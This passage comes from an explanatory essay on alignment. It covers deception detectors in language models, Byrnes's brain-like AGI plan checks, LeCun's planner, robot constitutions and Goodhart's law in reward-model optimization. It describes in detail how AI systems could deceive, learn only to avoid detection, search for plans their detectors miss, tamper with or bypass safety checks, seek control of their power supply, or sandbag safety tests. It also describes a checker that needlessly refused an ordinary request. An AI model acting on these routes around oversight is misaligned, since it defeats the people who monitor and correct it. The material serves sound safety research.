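He mentions stopping the critic's training early, after it has learned good values but before it has learned to value the reward itself. Byrnes doubts that the critic would learn them in that order. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he argues that coming across as honest is easier to learn than being honest. How someone comes across affects what the other person does next, so a system trained on prediction gets constant practice at that, while whether a remark is true may make no difference for years.

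### Detectors in current language models

Researchers can conveniently test some of this in language models, because they can read the models' internal activity and attach detectors to it. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023) found a lookalike in practice. They studied a method that looks for a model's knowledge without labels, by searching its activity for a quantity that behaves as truth should, so that a claim and its denial get probabilities that add up to one. When the researchers gave models film reviews with a remark about whether a character called Alice thought each review was positive, the method tended to find Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Her opinion meets the same condition, since she can't hold a view and its opposite.

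Detectors trained with labels have done better. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One set of training examples contrasted the model's activity under instructions to be honest with its activity under instructions to deceive, and another came from simple role-playing scenes. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including one where the model had traded on inside information and concealed it, and one where it deliberately did badly on a safety test. Given a random deceptive response and a random honest one, the probes scored the deceptive one higher 96% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the setting. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses raised a false alarm, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive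 responses.

That is an impressive jump from artificial examples to unfamiliar settings, and it counts against the most pessimistic reading of the tank story. But the researchers judged the probes too weak to be a robust defence, and one reason to agree is the number of false alarms. If one plan in a thousand is deceptive, then among 100,000 plans the probe would catch about 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag 999 harmless ones, so more than nine flags in ten would be false alarms. That rate is acceptable if a flag only sends the planner back to look for another option, but not if every flag interrupts a person.

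Later the same year, *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) reported less favourable results. It collected over 70,000 lies and honest answers from four open models, varying the model's reason for lying and what the lie was about. The detectors it tested, some of which read the models' internal activity, consistently missed certain kinds of lie. They did worst where nobody could tell from the transcript alone whether the model had lied. For example, someone who knew only what the assistant said on the phone could not tell that its report of toothache was false.

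Even a good score can be hard to interpret. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to test a detector, because they seldom know for certain that a model is deceiving anyone. A model that makes a false statement may be mistaken or playing an assigned role. If researchers judge doubtful cases by their own impression of the model's behaviour, they are again testing for what a person would say.

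All of these experiments on lying use the model's own responses. None tested whether a probe trained on other characters' lies would detect the model's own, so the success of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tells us little about a system that learns from recordings of other people. Researchers could easily run this test by training a probe only on stories in which one character deceives another, then testing it only on the model's own lies.

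### Why Alice's lie is not a rule for the system

Byrnes's detectors are about the system itself, such as "this thought / plan involves me being helpful", but the labels are about other people. This mismatch is the first-person problem. Byrnes wrote in 2021 that he was stuck on it, and a year later he still wasn't sure how to solve it.

One of Byrnes's readers suggested that a system with a good enough model of what Alice did wrong would notice that it is much like Alice and conclude that its own deception is bad too. Byrnes replied that it is consistent to think it bad for Alice to deceive Bob and good to do so oneself. The reader wondered whether capable minds might learn to put themselves in another's place anyway, and recalled experiments that seemed to show crows doing it. But Byrnes meant something more than understanding another's point of view. Someone who thinks it good for spiders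 to eat flies, he explained, can vividly imagine being a spider with a fly in front of it and still not want to eat the fly.

People sometimes adopt the values they observe in others. A teenager whose friends all wear green lipstick not only learns that they value it but wants some herself. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, which a machine will not have unless somebody builds them in. He also doubts that a machine would acquire them because they are useful, since changing its goals to match somebody else's would rarely help it achieve the goals it already has.

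A general desire to follow human norms would lead the system to apply the norms it learned from watching others to itself. It would then treat "Alice shouldn't deceive Bob" as at least weak evidence for "I shouldn't deceive Bob". Byrnes likes the idea but notes that it assumes the problem is already solved, because designers would first have to instil that desire using recordings in which the system is never the one following a norm.

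For a plan check to work, the system must recognise when its own plan involves lying, but it doesn't have to conclude that lying is wrong. The designers can add a line of code that discards any plan scoring above a threshold on deception. This makes the first-person problem smaller for a check than for a design in which the learned concept is the system's goal, but only as long as the planner can't bypass the check.

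Recognition may also be easier than it sounds. Suppose the world model stores what somebody is doing separately from who is doing it, so that its state is roughly a sum, h = h_act + h_agent. The score then depends on w·h_act + w·h_agent. The labelled films show humans both lying and telling the truth, so being human doesn't help to separate the two groups, and training should put little weight on it. The detector will mostly depend on the act, so the score should stay about the same if the assistant replaces Alice.

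Nobody knows whether a brain-like system would represent its own conduct in the same way as conduct it observes. Watching a person lie on a screen and composing its own sentence may produce very different activity inside the system, in which case the detector's weights would receive inputs they weren't trained on. The labels could also accidentally teach the detector to exempt the agent. Most of the software in the films might be answering machines and satnavs, which are never labeled as lying, so the detector would learn that software doesn't lie.

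Byrnes wants the system to object only to its own lies, but a detector that ignores who is lying would also object to other people's. If the assistant's world model predicts that the receptionist will falsely tell the next caller that the clinic is full after the assistant calls about a cancellation, the detector would respond to her lie just as it would to the assistant's own. The check would then reject an honest phone call.

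The designers need to know who is acting in a predicted episode as well as what they are doing. Byrnes has suggested using interpretability tools, methods for working out what a network's internal activity represents, to find how the world model represents the system itself. Designers might then recognise a thought as "I will do X" rather than "Bob is doing X", even without knowing what X is. They could then use labelled examples about Bob to correct the value function where it concerns the system. Byrnes had no particularly strong reason to think this was possible.

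### Labelling the system's own conduct

If examples of people's behavior aren't enough, the fallback is to label the system's own actions. Byrnes calls this the scary method. The actions may be dangerous, and the system may learn only to avoid getting caught.

How badly this goes depends on how well the system can predict which lies people will notice. Suppose a successful lie is worth 1 to it, and its supervisors take off 10 whenever they notice one, which happens 30% of the time. A system that can't tell in advance which lies they will notice learns that lying is worth

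0.3 × (1 − 10) + 0.7 × 1 = −2

on average, and stops. A system that can tell learns two separate lessons. The noticeable lies are worth −9 and the others are worth +1. The same labels that taught the first system to be honest have taught the second one to be careful, and the difference between them is only that the second one is better at predicting people. Training that looks successful on a weak system may therefore say little about a stronger one.

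Designers can improve the labels by staging the situations. They could record the assistant on a call with an actor who plays the receptionist, when they know that the woman it represents has no toothache. They would label the false story as deception even if the actor believed it. A few thousand such recordings would weaken the link between lying and getting caught, and would supply the first-person examples that films lack. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues collected their data in a similar way. But the designers know the truth in every recording they stage, so a detector that caught only lies the designers know about would fit all of them. A system that learned to recognise staged situations might also behave well only in those situations.

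Positive examples are harder to get than negative ones because sincere and feigned helpfulness look alike in a recording. This is much less of a problem for a deception check, which needs only clear cases of lying and a broad range of ordinary conduct for comparison.

Byrnes saw one way the labels might still be good enough. If the system ended up wanting both to be honest and not to get caught, and rejected any plan on which those desires conflicted, its desire to be honest would still rule out an undetectable lie. He thought this approach was fraught, and it assumes that some of the desire to be honest survived training.

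### Approval, and the limits of watching

The lipstick example suggests a different remedy, which is to build something like the human instincts into the machine so that it adopts the standards it observes as its own. Most of Byrnes's recent work is on this approach. He thinks a machine could learn sympathy from videos, because a person on a screen can be visibly happy or sad. But to learn to want approval, it would have to deal with living people who judge what it does, because nobody in a video is reacting to the machine.

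Relying on approval brings back the problem of lookalike concepts. Suppose a machine admires someone called Hugh and wants him to think well of it. Its designers can choose whom it admires, but they have little control over what it learns to do for his approval. The machine may or may not have been honest on the occasions when Hugh was pleased, and all those occasions had in common was that he expressed approval. Byrnes expects this to produce a machine that wants to make a good impression on Hugh and would lie to do so.

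He prefers an indirect alternative, modelled partly on himself. The machine would have a built-in dislike of being confused and a delight in working things out. It would come to admire people who share those tastes, and eventually take pride in being clear and truthful with others. He admits that nobody who understood algorithms but not people would propose this, and he can't decide whether that is terrifying or encouraging. In 2026 he wrote that he was "currently much more pessimistic" about planting concepts directly, which includes learning them from labelled video, than about the approach through social instincts. He also wondered whether programmers might find a third route for machines, one that uses interpretability and has no counterpart in people, but he couldn't say what it would look like.

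### Bringing self and other closer together

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to directly change how a model represents itself and others. Their starting point was that to deceive somebody, a system has to treat what it knows and wants differently from what the other person knows and wants. They gave language models pairs of nearly identical prompts, one about the model and the other about somebody else, and trained the models by penalising the distance between their internal activity for the two prompts. The training used no labels for honesty.

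To test the effect, they told each model a story in which a would-be burglar called Bob asks which of two rooms to go to. The deceptive response is to send him to the room without the valuable item.

| Model | Deceptive responses before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 9.3 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100 | 2.7 |

The models' general abilities declined little or not at all. The effects on deception are large for a method that never mentions honesty, and they suggest that how a model represents itself is related to whether it deceives.

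They don't yet show that the models treat other people's standards as their own. A model whose representations of "I" and "Bob" have moved together might name the room with the valuables simply because that is where it would go itself. It would then be answering a question about Bob as if it were a question about itself, and would happen to come out honest. The stories are also short and much alike, and the larger models deceived Bob every time before training, so the test leaves open how the method would fare on lies that take several steps. (By most people's norms, sending a burglar to the wrong room is the right thing to do. A check for norm-following might well prefer the models as they were.)

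The dental assistant couldn't work with complete overlap anyway, because to predict the call, its world model has to represent that the receptionist doesn't know what the assistant knows. Carauleanu and colleagues brought the representations closer without merging them, and how close they need to be probably depends on the task.

Overlap also conflicts with what Byrnes asks for. It could transfer a standard from Alice to the system, as the first-person problem requires. But it could just as well transfer one the other way, so that a system trained to object to its own lies came to object to everyone's. Byrnes wants the system to apply what it learns about lying from Alice to its own conduct, without interfering with hers.

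## How does a planner use the learned concept?

A woman paid $125 for a coffee machine that arrived nine days late. She had already bought another one, so she asks her software assistant to get her money back. Suppose the assistant has reliable detectors for honesty and norm-following, which work on its own conduct as well as on other people's. It still needs a procedure for turning their scores into a decision, because with a bad one it could send the shop a message that its detectors had recognised as a lie.

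A planner of the kind Byrnes has in mind would work roughly like this.

1. The planner proposes some plans. It could write to the shop truthfully (plan A), claim that the machine arrived broken (plan B) or do nothing (plan C).
2. The world model predicts the course of each plan. If s₀ is the present situation and a₀ is the plan's first action, the model M predicts the next situation, s₁ = M(s₀, a₀), then s₂ = M(s₁, a₁), and so on to the end. Here it predicts that the shop will pay in full with probability 0.32 under plan A and 0.8 under plan B, which makes the expected refunds $40 and $100.
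3. The detectors score the predicted course and also the plan itself. Suppose the assistant writes that the box "was standing in a puddle", which is true, and the shop pays. Only the plan reveals that the assistant chose those words to suggest water damage.
4. The system combines the scores into a verdict on each plan.
5. It takes the first step of the best acceptable plan, observes the result and starts again. If no plan is acceptable, it does nothing or asks a person.

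Byrnes proposes writing into the source code that doing nothing is always acceptable. Doing nothing needs this exemption because one of the safety detectors responds to whether the system is being helpful, and ignoring a customer who wants a refund is not helpful. A strict minimum on every detector would therefore rule out the fallback of doing nothing too.

### What goes into the verdict

Byrnes sorts his detectors into three groups. The six safety detectors cover properties such as honesty and norm-following. Task detectors, such as "this plan will lead to a better solar panel design", measure progress on whatever people built the system to do. Dictionary-word detectors only inform the programmers and don't count towards the verdict. If the detector for "violin" did count, the planner would have a reason to bring violins into its plans or keep them out.

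Byrnes thinks a system guided by task detectors alone would obviously be catastrophic, but he doesn't think designers can leave out preferences about results. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he argues that a system with no such preferences would achieve nothing of note, because it is hard to get things done without wanting them done. A less careful company would then build a system that did have them. So judging a plan means weighing results against conduct, and the obvious way to do that is to add their scores.

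| Plan | Expected refund ($) | Honesty | Norm-following | Refund + 30 × (sum of the two scores) | At least 0.8 on both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: write truthfully | 40 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 97 | Yes |
| B: claim it arrived broken | 100 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 115 | No |
| C: do nothing | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 59.4 | Yes |

If the planner adds the terms together, it picks plan B, because the extra $60 outweighs the low scores from both detectors. If each score must be at least 0.8, the planner rejects plan B and picks plan A, because plan A brings in more than doing nothing.

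The designers could try to make addition work by giving the scores more weight. Plan A beats plan B once the weight is above 60/1.4, or about 43. Above 500, plan C wins, because a loss of 0.04 on each score then outweighs $40. Any weight between 43 and 500 therefore works for the coffee machine. But if the woman wants a refund for a cancelled holiday that cost a hundred times as much, and the scores are the same, the weight must be above 4,286 to prevent the lie. No single weight works for both purchases. The minimum of 0.8 works for both because it does not depend on the price.

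Byrnes rejects simple addition for much the same reason. Besides minimum scores, he suggests a formula with strongly diminishing returns, though he claims no expertise in the details. One such formula adds the logarithms of the scores. With the same weight of 30, plan A gets 36.9, plan B gets 3.4 and plan C gets −0.6. A logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches zero, so no refund could make up for a score of exactly zero. But plan B's honesty score is 0.10, so it would still win if the lie brought in more than about $133.

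Minimum scores can reject good plans and let harmful ones pass. If each of six safety detectors wrongly fails 5% of good plans, and their mistakes are independent, the system will reject about 26% of good plans. When a detector is trained on yes-or-no labels, the score reflects how likely a plan is to involve a lie, not how serious the lie would be. A plan that is certain to include one white lie might score 0.02 for honesty and fail, while a plan with a 10% chance of ruinous fraud scores 0.90 and passes. The designers could set a stricter minimum for fraud, but they would need a separate detector for it.

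### When the world model is wrong

A harmful plan can pass the check even if the detector works well and the scores are combined sensibly, because the detector evaluates only what the world model predicts.

Suppose the assistant's truthful letter mentions that the courier left the parcel at the wrong house for a week. The detector for "nobody gets hurt" gives 0.98 to the outcome in which the shop pays the refund itself and 0.15 to the one in which the shop takes it out of the courier's wages. But the world model puts the probability of the second outcome at 1%, when it is really 60%.

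Score the system calculates: 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.97

Score with the right probabilities: 0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.48

The plan easily passes the 0.8 minimum, but it should have failed. The assistant needed to know more about how shops treat couriers. More labelled films would not help, because the detector made no mistake.

The system could instead judge each plan by the worst future it predicts. That would catch this case, because the 1% version scores only 0.15. But nearly every plan has some bad future with a probability of 1%, so the system would rarely do anything. It would also fail if the world model never predicts the courier's loss.

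Detectors differ in how much they depend on the forecast. Whether the assistant is lying depends mostly on what it believes when it writes the letter, so an honesty detector can be right even if the assistant has no idea how the shop will respond. A detector for harm or for human flourishing depends on everything that happens afterwards. This is another reason to check plans against concepts about conduct, such as honesty. An honesty detector won't catch mistaken beliefs, though. If the assistant has confused the coffee machine with a kettle that did arrive broken, it will sincerely make a false claim, and the detector should let it through.

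### LeCun's planner

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, sketched an architecture with a similar loop in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which does not report a working system. One module proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the situations that would follow, and a cost module rates the system's "discomfort" in each situation as a number. The planner looks for the actions with the lowest total cost.

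The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is built in, and training can't change it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the system and "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" as examples of what it measures. The other part, the critic, learns to predict what the intrinsic cost will be later on. Slides from a talk by LeCun (2022) divide both parts into smaller components. In the paper, the cost of a situation s is a weighted sum of these:

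C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

where each IC is a built-in cost, each TC is a trained one, and the u's and v's are weights.

This approach again adds terms together, so a big enough gain on the task can outweigh a broken constraint. In later talks, LeCun has called the approach "objective-driven AI" and described the built-in safety terms as guardrails. They would act as guardrails if they worked like the minimum of 0.8. If they are only terms in a sum, they have the same weakness as the weight of 30 in the refund example. The paper also lets another module, the configurator, adjust the intrinsic cost for different tasks. Training may be unable to change a safety term, but the configurator can nearly disable it by setting its weight close to zero.

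The slides describe a shortcut that could bypass the check. Planning is slow, so the system can use its plans to train a faster module that acts without planning, much as a person drives a familiar route. The faster module has learned from plans that passed the check, but nothing checks its actions in a new situation unless the designers keep the slow planning loop running alongside it.

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects mainly to the contents of the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper suggests including hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that dislikes a low battery and suspects that people may not recharge it has a reason to get control of its own electricity supply. Byrnes doesn't think removing these three drives would be enough. The system may need curiosity to learn at all, and many other goals,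 including designing a better solar cell, also give a system reasons to seek power.

The paper also proposes drives that would make the system kind, such as pleasure at the joy of people nearby, but describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how LeCun would build them. In Byrnes's version, people rate video frames from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether people nearby are joyful, whether the robot is in human company, whether somebody is praising it and whether anybody is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain counted negatively, and the designers freeze the network inside the cost module. The network is a concept detector trained on labelled video, much like those in Byrnes's own proposal.

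Byrnes then imagines that the AI straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin, and that they deliriously thank it for leaving the drip on. This plan could get perfect marks on all five questions. He doesn't claim that the AI would certainly do this, but he sees no strong reason to believe it wouldn't. Setting a minimum for each score would not help, because minimums only reject a plan if at least one score is low, and none of the five questions is about consent or norms.

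Byrnes says such a system has to generalise beyond its experience in two places. The frozen network must rate scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic must predict the cost of plans unlike any the system has tried. An error in either could make a terrible plan look wonderful, and a planner that searches hard is likely to find such errors. When a commenter on his post said this unsolved problem seemed to be basically the whole of alignment, Byrnes agreed and said he didn't think LeCun's paper made any progress on it.

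The reply *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to LeCun's architecture, which it calls H-JEPA. One idea from the same exchange was to train many separate parts of the critic to judge whether a plan shows a good grasp of ethics, communication, game theory and other disciplines. Byrnes answered that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinion of good ethics mattered.

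LeCun has treated AI safety as an engineering problem like aircraft safety, which engineers achieved through extensive testing and redesign. Byrnes compares the paper to a plan for breeding a new intelligent species that barely addresses whether the species will care about people, a question he thinks researchers should settle before they do anything else. The aircraft comparison holds as long as engineers can find a faulty guardrail in testing and repair it. Byrnes expects that to stop being true once a system can plan around its engineers.

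### Robots with written rules

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built a simpler version of the check for robots. They wrote the standard as a list of rules, called a constitution, and asked a vision-language model whether an instruction breaks it. They worked at Google DeepMind and mostly used its model Gemini 1.5 Pro.

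They generated most of their constitutions from pictures.

1. They took ordinary scenes from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks in homes and offices.
2. Gemini proposed a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change.
3. Gemini invented contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each. For example, a demolition robot may pick up the chainsaw to cut a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the dinner table may not.
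4. It also wrote rules to prevent the bad outcomes, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
5. A program merged the rules, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with earlier ones.
6. In some versions, a language model then looked for a case in which a rule gave the wrong answer, amended the rule and repeated the process.

To check an instruction, the model receives the constitution, a picture and a description of the robot's situation. It answers whether the instruction breaks a rule, gives its reason and suggests a correction. In one case, a robot chef receives an instruction to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. The model finds a violation and suggests turning the stove off first. (A robot that fell back on doing nothing at this point would leave the stove burning. In the middle of a task, doing nothing is not always safe.)

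The researchers compared the model's judgments with people's judgments of the same instructions. To simulate a judge with corrupted values, they repeated the test after telling the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution.

| Rules | Length in characters | Agreement with people (%) | Agreement after the swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 |
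| 32 rules generated from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8 | 78.9 |
| 128 rules generated from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 |

The best result that Sermanet and colleagues report, 84.3%, is the average of the two figures in the last row. For an uncorrupted model, the rules raised agreement by only about four points, and part of that gain may come from the wording of the question. Without rules, the model was asked whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than asking whether it breaks a rule. The researchers also compared 339 constitutions, so the best one's score will be partly due to chance. Rules could even make the model worse. A set of 32 rules generated from pictures scored 79.1% before any amendments and 86.7% after five rounds.

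The rules helped much more when the model's values were corrupted. "Do not exit the fenced area" means the same to a judge with bad values as to one with good values, but "be good" does not. However, a list of such specific rules has to be long to cover enough cases. The longest constitution in the table would fill a fairly thick book, and the model has to process all of it for every check.

Another test used text based on injury reports from American hospitals, such as one about a man slicing carrots who might forget to use the guard. Gemini agreed with people 89.7% of the time without rules and 94.7% of the time with six generated rules. The test has only 163 human labels, so the difference is roughly eight answers.

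The researchers also tested the check as a second line of defence in seven driving situations where attackers had already tricked a model into giving a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. The check caught all seven commands with several of the constitutions. It also caught all seven with no constitution when the prompt told the model to reason step by step and to ignore claims that the situation wasn't real. All seven commands were dangerous, so a checker that rejected everything would also have scored 100%.

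The model raised false alarms in a live video demonstration. It correctly allowed a knife to be used on a banana and rejected its use on a hand, but another time it refused to let anyone cut the banana because the fruit was fragile. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that interpreting rules requires common sense. They propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction before it reached the robot's motors, but they did not build it.

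This is only a partial test of learning norms by observation, because nobody in the original pictures breaks a rule or gets told off. Gemini used its prior knowledge to generate hypothetical dangers and write the rules, and the pictures served mainly as prompts for situations that robots might meet. The check also leaves out the second step of the loop, since no separate world model predicts what will happen. The model has to guess the consequences as it processes the instruction.

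### Plans, steps and thoughts

Sermanet and colleagues check one instruction at a time. This is quick and needs only a short forecast, but it misses plans whose steps are harmless by themselves. For example, the assistant could order a second coffee machine, pack the old one in the new box and post it back as unused. A harmful step may also look harmless because the checker lacks a crucial fact. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot told to deliver the cake it is carrying on its back, when the package is really a bomb. They point out that no constitution can help if the checker has only the attacker's description.

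A check on the whole plan could catch the trick with the boxes, because the world model would predict that the shop receives a used machine. But long forecasts are unreliable. If the model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.98, it will get all of a 50-step plan right only 36% of the time. The check also shouldn't average the steps' scores, because this can hide a lie. If 49 steps score 0.99 for honesty and one scores 0.10, the average is still 0.97. Using the lowest score solves this but causes more false alarms. If the check wrongly fails 1% of honest steps, it will reject about 40% of honest 50-step plans.

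It makes sense for an assistant that sends letters and spends money to use both. It can check each step as it goes, which takes little computation, and check the whole plan before doing anything it can't undo, such as posting the parcel.

Byrnes's detectors would respond even earlier. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, he treats a plan as a type of thought, so the value function judges it while it is still forming. The idea of calling the machine broken would become unappealing before the assistant wrote anything. This could catch intentions that never appear in a written plan, and the planner would spend less time on plans it would later have to drop.

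However, the detectors would have to run on every thought, and many innocent thoughts involve deception. To judge whether the shop means to pay "within 28 days", the assistant has to imagine that the shop is lying. If the detector makes that thought unappealing too, the assistant will be easy to fool. The detector therefore has to distinguish intending to lie from suspecting a lie, and labels on films don't usually mark that difference.

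Checking thoughts also affects how the system treats changes to its own values, since a plan to change them is also a thought. Byrnes gives the example of a parent who avoids nihilist philosophy because it might make him stop caring about his children. A reader replied that the same process protects bad values. Someone who thinks that a piece of paper counts as a moon will, by that standard, see any correction as a loss of moons. The reader added that it is hard to persuade people that what they call a love of peace and harmony is really cowardice. An assistant that had learned to count misleading hints as honest might likewise reject a plan to correct its honesty detector.

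## What happens when the planner searches hard for plans that pass?

The assistant compared three plans for getting the refund for the coffee machine. It could just as easily draft 10,000 letters to the shop and send the one with the best score. Drafting more letters will probably make the best one better, but it also raises the chance that one of them is dishonest in a way the honesty detector misses. If that letter scores highest, the assistant will send it.

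This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The harder a planner searches for plans that score high on a check, the less we can learn about a plan from its high score.

### Why high scores mislead

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes several causes. The simplest is noise. Suppose a letter's score is its true honesty plus a random error. The highest-scoring letter out of thousands is probably quite honest, but random error has probably raised its score too. If honesty and error both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a letter that scores four points above average is on average only two points more honest than usual. Noise of this kind wastes part of the search but doesn't make it harmful, because a higher score still means a more honest letter on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to deal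 with, since designers can use Bayes' rule to correct the scores.

Extreme cases are harder to handle. Suppose honest people in the labelled films admit to small faults more often than liars do, so the detector gives a higher score for each admission. This works for ordinary letters, which contain one or two admissions. But the best-scoring of 10,000 drafts might contain fourteen, several of them about things that never happened. The link between admissions and honesty doesn't hold for a draft so unlike the examples. This failure can be sudden, so a modest search may produce good results without revealing the problem.

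The third cause is a conflict of aims. The planner's goal is to get the refund, and a lie would bring in more money. If it chooses the most lucrative letter that passes the honesty check, it will favour the lies that the detector misses, even if it doesn't intend to fool the detector. A planner that could predict what its detectors would flag might also write letters to avoid being flagged.

Manheim and Garrabrant add a causal version, in which someone changes the measure directly, as when a teacher alters students' grades. A system that tampered with its detector's output would be doing the same.

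### One bad plan in 10,000

Suppose one letter in 10,000 is bad but scores above every good letter. If the assistant drafts n letters independently and sends the one that scores highest, it will send a bad letter whenever it has drafted one. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

The last column of the table shows what the assistant gains by drafting more letters, if the usefulness of good letters is normally distributed and the detector ranks them correctly.

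| Letters drafted | Chance of sending a bad one | Average usefulness of the best good letter (standard deviations above an ordinary one) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.9 |

Every row uses the same detector. Increasing the number of letters from 100 to 10,000 makes the best good letter somewhat better, but it also makes the planner 63 times as likely to choose a bad letter.

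Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the problem. Designers who tried the detector on 1,000 letters would have a 90% chance of seeing no such mistake. They would need about 30,000 letters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A planner can also search more efficiently than by drafting letters at random. Suppose a letter fools the detector only if it contains four unusual phrases, each of which appears in one draft in ten. Random drafting would take 10,000 attempts on average to produce a letter with all four. But if each phrase raises the score a little, a planner that works on one phrase at a time and keeps every improvement needs only about 40. The number of candidates a planner tries can therefore greatly understate the search pressure.

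The example also illustrates a theoretical result that a learned score with a low average error can still rank a bad choice highest. The average depends on how often each plan normally occurs, and the planner changes that. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a version that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023. In that version, the score is a weighted sum of known features, learned from people's choices between pairs of options. With enough data, the estimated score converges on the true one, but a system trained to maximise the estimate can still fail. A system that marks down options it has little evidence about succeeds, provided the data adequately cover the options it needs to judge. In the example, the labelled films would have to include something like the letters that a determined planner writes, and ordinary films probably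 don't.

### Experiments on learned scores

In 2021, one of Byrnes's readers said he had never seen a formal argument that a given amount of optimisation produces a given chance of trouble. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured something close to this for language models. They studied reward models, networks that learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Like a concept detector, a reward model learns from examples of human judgment and outputs a score.

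Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as a stand-in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, then picked the answers that the smaller models scored highest and scored them with the large model.

To measure how far this selection moves a system from its usual behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

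D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the original probability of answer x and P(x) is its probability after optimisation. If the probabilities haven't changed, D is zero. Picking the best of n answers gives D = ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 8.2 for 10,000.

As the search widened, the true score rose and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. For the best of n, the gain in the true score followed

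R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of D, and α and β depend on the reward model. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Suppose that the gain peaks at 100 answers. According to the formula, a quarter of it would be gone at 10,000 answers and all of it at about five million.

Gao and colleagues think that noise explains part of the gap between the learned and true scores, and that extreme cases are the main cause of the true score's eventual fall. Larger reward models and more labels both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Making the model that wrote the answers five times as large did not make the problem worse, which is mildly reassuring about more capable planners. But the researchers didn't think any of their models could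 deliberately manipulate a score, and they warn that the pattern may not hold for models that can.

Some training methods skip the separate reward model and train a language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern for these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for the models' known tendency to write longer answers didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. Likewise, if designers stopped the assistant from padding its letters with admissions, it might exploit something else.

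Aouad and colleagues repeated the main experiment with newer models and asked how many labels a given amount of search requires. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people. Three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the best true score that any amount of selection achieved.

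That peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. It closely followed the square root of ln M, which increases by only about 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest learner, ln M fitted practically as well as its square root, so the exact formula is less certain than the fact that growth was slow.

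They also proved a limit on the gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{D, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the true scores and p is the chance that a labelled answer is relevant to a new prompt. Once D exceeds the logarithm, further search can't raise the limit. For a planner that picks the best of n, this means that the number of candidates worth comparing grows roughly in step with the number of relevant labels. The proof assumes that true scores are independent and normally distributed, and that whoever chooses the pairs to label doesn't know the scores in advance.

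This gives designers a rule for how the search should grow with the data, but not for where to stop. The researchers found the peak by consulting the stand-in judge, and designers have no such judge for honesty. The curves also show only averages. A small fall in the average could mean that every answer is slightly worse or that one in a thousand is disastrous, and the main purpose of a plan check is to prevent disasters.

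### Rare, enormous errors

Too much search can be either useless or harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law and prove that which one occurs depends on how common very large errors are.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies a similar idea to the usual safeguard in training language models, which is to subtract a penalty proportional to D from the average score. With the penalty, the system gains nothing by straying far from its original behaviour for a small improvement. Kwa and colleagues write the score as S = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

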